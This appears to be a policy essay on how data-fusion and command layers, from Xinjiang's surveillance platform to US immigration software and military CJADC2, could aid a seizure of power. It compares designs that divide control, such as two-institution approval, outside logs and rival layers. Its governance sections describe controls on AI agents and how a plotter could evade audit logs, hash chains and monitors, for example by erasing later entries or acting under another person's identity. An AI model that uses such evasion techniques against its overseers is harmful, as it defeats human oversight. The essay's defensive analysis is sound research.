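The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said that there were no detention camps, only vocational centres that prevented terrorism, that trainees could go home regularly, and that Xinjiang had not had a terrorist incident in three years. China Daily, a state newspaper, argued that using big data to improve "social governance" is common internationally, and that visiting officials had helped residents in practical ways.

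The evidence that the documents are genuine is fairly strong, although they reached the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, who had a reason to want them published. Several experts judged them authentic, and former detainees corroborated their contents, according to ICIJ's *About the China Cables Investigation*. ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* adds that two people who had seen Zhu's signature before recognized it. Under a manual leaked with the bulletins, staff must double-lock dormitory doors to prevent escapes, which is hard to reconcile with the embassy's account of trainees' freedom.

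In 2022 the UN human rights office found serious violations in Xinjiang and said China might have committed crimes against humanity (Security Management, *UN Investigation Finds China Committed 'Serious Human Rights Violations' in Xinjiang*). China replied that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies" and interferes in its internal affairs (WorldECR, 2022).

The policy of mass detention came from China's leaders, not from the software. Officials could have drawn up lists on paper, though probably more slowly and with less information about each person.

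### Joining civilian records in the United States

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It required agencies to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to remove internal rules that prevented agencies from sharing them. The stated purpose was to find fraud and overpayments. A benefits office might, for example, use death records to stop paying someone who has died. The order applies only as far as the law permits, so it did not repeal the statutes that keep some records apart.

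The main general statute, the Privacy Act of 1974, forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. One exception covers "routine uses", which an agency announces in advance and which must be compatible with its reason for collecting the data. Another lets a law-enforcement agency obtain records by stating in writing what it wants and why. The act mainly protects citizens and permanent residents, so many of the people immigration officers are looking for cannot rely on it.

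An early test case involved the Social Security Administration's records. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland restricted access to them by staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June while the case continued. The plaintiffs could still win a final judgment under the Privacy Act, but the team could access the records in the meantime.

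Tax records have stronger protection. Section 6103 of the tax code makes them confidential, and investigators of non-tax crimes can obtain them only under specific conditions. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a procedure for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to request the addresses of people under criminal investigation. Immigrant groups sued, but in May Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement because, as written, it appeared to comply with the law.

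ICE then asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about some 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS gave it about 47,000 addresses. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had probably broken the law in doing so, and she put the sharing policy on hold. The two rulings are compatible because Friedrich considered the text of the agreement, while Kollar-Kotelly considered what the agencies had done. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Friedrich's refusal. At that point neither case had settled how much tax data ICE may use.

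Immigration enforcement software links records to decisions about whom to arrest. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which is meant to help staff prioritize arrests, track people who leave the country and follow cases through to deportation. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ICE officers also used a Palantir tool called ELITE. It shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current.

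### Records, tasks and people

The table compares only how the systems work. The two countries' treatment of the people concerned is not comparable. Human Rights Watch points out that China has no independent courts or free press through which residents of Xinjiang could hold the authorities to account. In the United States, people sued over the data transfers, and judges ruled against the government in some of the cases.

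| | Xinjiang's platform | US data sharing and immigration software |
|---|---|---|
| Were only data joined? | No. The platform combined records and used them to direct officials | Yes for the executive order and the tax agreement; enforcement software also helps staff choose targets |
| Did the system issue tasks? | Yes. It sent missions, recorded the answers and scored officials | Public accounts do not establish that the software assigns officers or scores them for completing arrests |
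| How many people still had to act? | Very many: police, local leaders and visiting officials | Staff have to request records and choose cases, and officers have to make the arrests |

The US cases are closer to fusion, and the Xinjiang platform combines fusion with orchestration. The difference matters when an official has doubts. If an ICE officer gets an address from a database, someone still has to decide that she should go there, and she or her supervisor may choose another case, but a Xinjiang official who gets a mission on his phone has to send back an answer. This contrast comes at least as much from the governments as from the software, because scores are far more frightening where officials can be detained for disloyalty.

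A tool that ranks people can guide officers without giving orders. If supervisors set a target for arrests, officers will probably start with the people whose addresses have the highest scores. ICE could also add assignments and performance scores later without obtaining new records, so laws that restrict only data sharing might not prevent this.

A government may have good reasons to check one database against another, and sharing data does not amount to seizing power. But legal barriers work best before a transfer. By the time Kollar-Kotelly ruled in November, ICE had held the addresses for three months. A court can forbid an agency to use records it already has, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an officer got an address from a tax return.

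## Which designs keep connected functions under separate control?

A single layer could make a seizure of power harder if it checked every request against the same rules and nobody could quietly change those rules. Most engineers who write about controlling AI agents favour a central layer of this kind. Their arguments for it and their warnings about whoever runs it also apply to armed forces.

### The case for central oversight

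*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes putting AI programs and their human users under one control plane, the part of a software system that sets and enforces rules for the rest. In one example, a hospital program recommends changing a patient's dose of a high-risk drug. The control plane holds back every order to the pharmacy until a clinician approves in writing, and for the riskiest drugs a second clinician must also review the case independently. It records the recommendation, the rules in force and the approvals in a ledger that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

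Braga and colleagues plan a similar arrangement for Brazil's navy, army and air force. Their AI agents would have the most freedom when handling administrative data and the least when working near weapons, where a human would directly control any action that had an effect. A detention order could likewise go through the same checks whichever service issued it.

Separate checks can miss a plot that a central one would catch. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a series of actions may do harm even if the rules permit each one. Suppose one officer looks up a senator's address, another reserves a helicopter and a third asks for a detention team. Three separate offices might approve these as routine, while software monitoring all the requests could pause the sequence and alert someone.

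*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simple model to estimate what such checks are worth. An instruction passes through eight handoffs between AI agents. At each one, there is an 8 per cent chance that it asks for more authority than the sender has. Without checks, the chance that the final action exceeds what anyone authorized is

1 − (1 − 0.08)^8 ≈ 0.49, or 49%

If software catches 95 per cent of the excessive requests at each handoff, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Another check at the point of action, catching 90 per cent of what remains, reduces it to 0.3 per cent. The book's inputs are illustrative, and its calculation assumes that errors at different handoffs are independent, which would be wrong if one attacker controlled what entered the chain.

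The checks themselves need not slow an operation much. In Tallam's prototype, the average decision took between 5 and 15 microseconds, although the prototype only simulated the agents and the systems they acted on. Human approval takes far longer, and Tallam warns that people who receive too many requests with too little context will start approving them without thinking.

Central oversight would have improved on the Army's early NGC2 prototype, which kept no log of what users did. Splitting the prototype into several systems with equally weak controls would not have made it much safer.

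### Who can change the rules

Kang and colleagues' design lets administrators change policies while the system runs, and allows temporary exceptions that someone has approved in advance and logged. Hospitals and armies both need this flexibility. But the proposal does not specify who appoints the approvers. If the hospital's director could replace any clinician who declined to sign, the second signature would add little protection.

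Heads of government often have this power. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. Officials whom a president can replace, like interchangeable AI suppliers, give little protection unless all of them refuse.

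*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that whoever controls the central software "controls every agent's authority". It recommends that several people approve any policy change, that administrators hold special permissions only while they need them, and that nobody be able to alter the log. Its main safeguard is a rule that an agent can pass on only authority it already has. This works against a hacked agent in the middle of a chain, but it hardly limits a president or defence secretary, who starts with very broad authority.

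*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a foundational 1975 paper on computer security by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes two ways of controlling who can change permissions. Under hierarchical control, permissions form a tree, and the holder of one permission can change those below it, so whoever holds the top permission can eventually change everything. Under self control, each permission contains its own list of the people who may change it. An armed force could use self control to let different officials change the army's permissions and the navy's, with no account in the software having authority over both.

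A usurper might also alter the records. Engineers often protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so removing an entry leaves a visible break. Tallam deleted one entry at random in each of 2,000 trials, and the chain revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions. The other deletions left no break because they removed the last entry, whose fingerprint no later entry contained.

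A plotter would probably erase every entry made after his plot began, rather than delete entries at random, and the chain alone would never reveal it. In the trials, detection rose to 100 per cent when the software also regularly certified which entry was the latest. This helps against a plotter only if someone outside his control keeps the certificates.

Tallam also proposes rerunning past decisions to check that they followed the recorded rules. This could expose an administrator who secretly bypassed a rule, but not a usurper who formally changed the rule first.

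Another check compares the central log with records from the equipment that carried out the orders. A drone's own flight log, for example, might include a mission that is missing from the central log. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison for AI agents, but notes that it misses actions an agent gets a person or another program to take under their own identity. Applying a platform's controls to its own internal agents is also not enough. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a platform that does this, but notes that it is not evidence that the controls are correct.

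### Two keys and two jobs

An older remedy from computer security is to make it impossible for one person to carry out a dangerous act alone. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege and credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it applied to computers. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes their explanation that once a lock needs two keys, different people or organizations can hold them, and "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way when the customer holds one key and the bank holds the other.

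David Clark and David Wilson applied a related idea, separation of duty, to business software in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). A company might have one employee order goods, another record their arrival and a third pay the invoice. An employee who invents a supplier would then need help to collect the money. Clark and Wilson also wanted to bar anyone who certifies a procedure from using it. In a military layer, this would stop a commander from writing a new rule for detentions and then detaining people under it.

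Both methods can fail if the people involved collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing participants at random, so that a dishonest employee could not arrange for an accomplice in advance. This gives much less protection against a minister who can replace everyone in the pool.

### Six ways to divide control

A usurper who relies on the layer needs it to reach the right functions, issue tasks, get units to comply, keep them from leaving and remain under his control long enough. Each design below removes at least one of these conditions. Every entry in the last column assumes that the head of government acts within the law or persuades the legislature to change it.

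| Design | Condition it breaks | Main cost | How a head of government could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers with narrow interfaces | Reaching every function | Duplicate software and slower joint planning | Order a wider interface or merge the programmes |
| Shared data without shared tasking | Issuing tasks | Extra time for orders that involve several commands | Order administrators to enable shared tasking |
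| Endpoint checks by units with their own commanders | Getting units to comply | Delays and mistaken refusals in war | Relieve the commanders or rewrite their standing orders |
| Two institutions approve changes to access rules | Reaching new functions and gaining new tasking powers | Slower changes to the system | Use an emergency exception or appoint allies to the other institution |
| Logs copied to a legislature or inspector general | Keeping control long enough | More people with access to secrets | Classify the logs more strictly or dismiss the inspector general |
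| Two rival layers | Keeping units from leaving | Almost twice the software and training | Merge the layers to save money |

A narrow interface accepts only a short list of message types. For example, a targeting layer could get a battery's rocket count from a supply layer without being able to read convoy routes or dispatch a truck. Each message could carry a label recording where its instructions came from, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes, and the label would stay attached when an AI agent summarized the message. This design keeps some of the inconvenience of swivel-chair analysis. Someone could also easily weaken it by adding one message type at a time, each with a sensible military reason.

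The services could share data but not tasking, so that every commander would see the same map while each service kept its own system for orders. An army general who wanted a navy drone would have to ask the navy. The separation is stronger if the shared software has no connection for sending tasks than if an administrator has switched that function off. Engineers could install a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, between the drone's control network and the shared map. The drone's video could then reach the map, but nobody could use the map to send the drone an order. A head of government could have the device removed, though this would take technicians and time at every site. Even with the device in place, he could use the map to watch other units or mislead them, so this design is weak on its own.

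Endpoint checks need rules that a unit can apply in time. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reviews 24 sources on AI agents and derives a test for whether software can enforce a rule at the moment of action. Someone must be able to observe the event, decide without too much ambiguity whether the rule applies, and intervene early enough. A ban on firing inside the country could pass this test if the weapon can determine its position. A requirement that every order be lawful would usually fail, because lawfulness may depend on disputed facts.

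Forethought tentatively suggests a simple hard limit, under which fully autonomous weapons could not fire on their own country's citizens. If people rebelled, only human soldiers could respond. Software could enforce this limit, while an officer with her own sources of information decided harder legal questions. She could still be dismissed. National Guard units are less exposed to this risk because they normally answer to governors, but federal law lets the president take command of them in certain circumstances.

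Requiring two institutions to approve changes to access rules does not delay ordinary wartime orders. Commanders can keep using the permissions they have, while anyone who wants a new data source or wider tasking powers needs approval from both institutions. Forethought recommends storing fingerprints of trained AI models in several safe places so that people can check the models for tampering. The two institutions could store fingerprints of the access rules in the same way.

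The other institution has to be independent of the first. Two offices in a defence department would not qualify, because both would answer to the same secretary. US law limits the alternatives, since the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress cannot keep a veto over executive decisions. A court is one possibility, because US officials already need a special court's approval for much of the national security surveillance they conduct inside the country. But in an emergency the attorney general can authorize that surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days, by which time a coup could be over. An emergency exception for the military layer would therefore need a much shorter deadline, or would have to apply only to operations abroad.

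Copying logs to an outside body takes little time but creates another target for spies, since full logs could reveal where every unit is. One compromise would be to send cryptographic fingerprints of all entries immediately, but the full text only of entries about domestic activity. If someone later changed an entry, its fingerprint would prove the change but wouldn't reveal the original text. Forethought wants several legislators from each major party to receive information about how AI is used, which would make it harder for one party's leaders to suppress a warning.

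An inspector general is easier to remove than a legislator. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. He could have dismissed them legally by giving proper notice and reasons. The defence secretary can also lawfully stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating some sensitive matters, as long as Congress is told. A legislature that holds its own copy of the log avoids both problems, though it may still have to fight over secrecy.

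Rival layers would have different vendors, administrators, servers and ontologies. If one layer reported that the government had fallen, units could check the other. In battle, however, people could be killed if the two layers' maps marked different vehicles as hostile. The layers also have to be independent of each other, which is doubtful for MSS and NGC2 because both use Palantir software.

Two layers could make a plot easier if each could task the whole force, because plotters would need to capture only one. It would be safer if both showed the full picture but each could task only some units. A president who wanted to combine them would have a respectable argument, since the Pentagon already hopes to give users a single interface, or "single pane of glass".

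### What nuclear command separates

US nuclear command is the closest working precedent for these designs. It has its own communications system, and it divides the evidence, codes and physical acts needed for a launch. Warning officers try to confirm a missile attack with both satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. Some weapons have coded locks, so the troops who hold them cannot arm them without a code from higher command. In the control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to act together, and a launch normally requires two centres to take part.

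These measures protect very well against a rogue officer or a thief, but they do not limit the president in the same way. He alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the defence secretary has to agree. The officers who receive the order check that it is authentic. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

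Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told senators in 2017 that he would not have proceeded with one, but that he did not know exactly what would happen after he refused. A country that copied the nuclear model for domestic operations would therefore get good protection against subordinates but little against the person at the top.

The main argument for letting one person order a nuclear launch is that an incoming missile may leave only minutes to respond. Arresting a legislator is rarely that urgent, so it would be reasonable to require more independent approvals for a domestic detention than the United States requires for a nuclear launch.

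Officials have planned for some connection between nuclear command and CJADC2. The Pentagon's public summary of its JADC2 strategy, released in 2022, listed integrating the two as one of five lines of effort. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that nuclear command would use parts of JADC2 and that the two needed an interface. Neither statement establishes which data or orders would pass through that interface, or that MSS would have any role.

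In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions. That promise would still allow satellite and radar warnings to pass through one fusion layer. A fault or a hostile administrator might then corrupt both, and the officers comparing them would no longer have two independent reports.

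### An order to detain legislators

Suppose a president has lost an election, and the legislature will meet in two days to confirm the result. He wants to keep 40 members away from the vote. His staff need to find them, send teams to detain them and hide the operation from everyone who might intervene. The president signs an order describing the 40 as suspects in a foreign plot.

Something similar may have been attempted in South Korea. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and soldiers entered the National Assembly. Hong Jang-won, then a deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that the military's counterintelligence commander had asked him to help track down politicians on a list, and that he did not help. Enough lawmakers reached the chamber to vote down martial law within hours. Many things contributed to this, including crowds outside and hesitant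 soldiers, but by Hong's account the commander had to ask another agency for the politicians' locations, which he would not have needed to do if a fusion layer had given him their phone data.

In the invented case, a central layer could compare the 40 names with a public list of legislators and block the order until it has two approvals. If the president can choose the approvers, he will probably get both approvals, and the log will contain a complete record of a properly approved order. The six designs could stop him at different points.

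| Design | Where it could stop the order | How the order could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate layers with narrow interfaces | Military staff cannot search civilian phone and travel records | The police layer has both the records and enough officers |
| Shared data without shared tasking | The president's staff have to persuade each unit's commander | They find all 40 members and telephone the addresses to a loyal unit |
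| Endpoint checks | A unit recognizes the names and refuses | The order gives only addresses, or describes the members as dangerous suspects |
| Two institutions approve access | A court refuses new access to domestic phone data | Existing permissions are enough, or an emergency exception lasts until after the vote |
| Outside logs | Legislative staff notice searches for members and warn them | Nobody reads the log in time, or an accomplice searches under an innocent person's account |
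| Two rival layers | Officers find no evidence of a foreign plot in the other layer | Both layers contain the same false intelligence report |

Checking whether the order is lawful would be harder than matching names. The US Constitution, for example, protects members of Congress from arrest while they attend a session, except in cases of treason, felony or breach of the peace. A president could accuse them of treason. A unit's software could still hold any order to detain a sitting legislator until a court confirmed it, without judging the accusation.

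That rule would work best with outside logs and two-institution control of access. Two-institution control could keep the president's staff from getting fresh location data, while an alert from the log would give members time to leave home or gather somewhere safe. If all three measures applied only to domestic operations, they would barely slow a war abroad. They would sometimes delay a justified arrest, and software would need a reliable way to recognize a domestic operation even when it was labeled as something else in the request.

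None of this would stop a president who already had a few hundred loyal officers and a list of home addresses, because he would not need the layer to find 40 people at home at night. The outside log might contain no trace of the operation, and the members would depend on someone in the unit to warn them and on other units being free to protect them.
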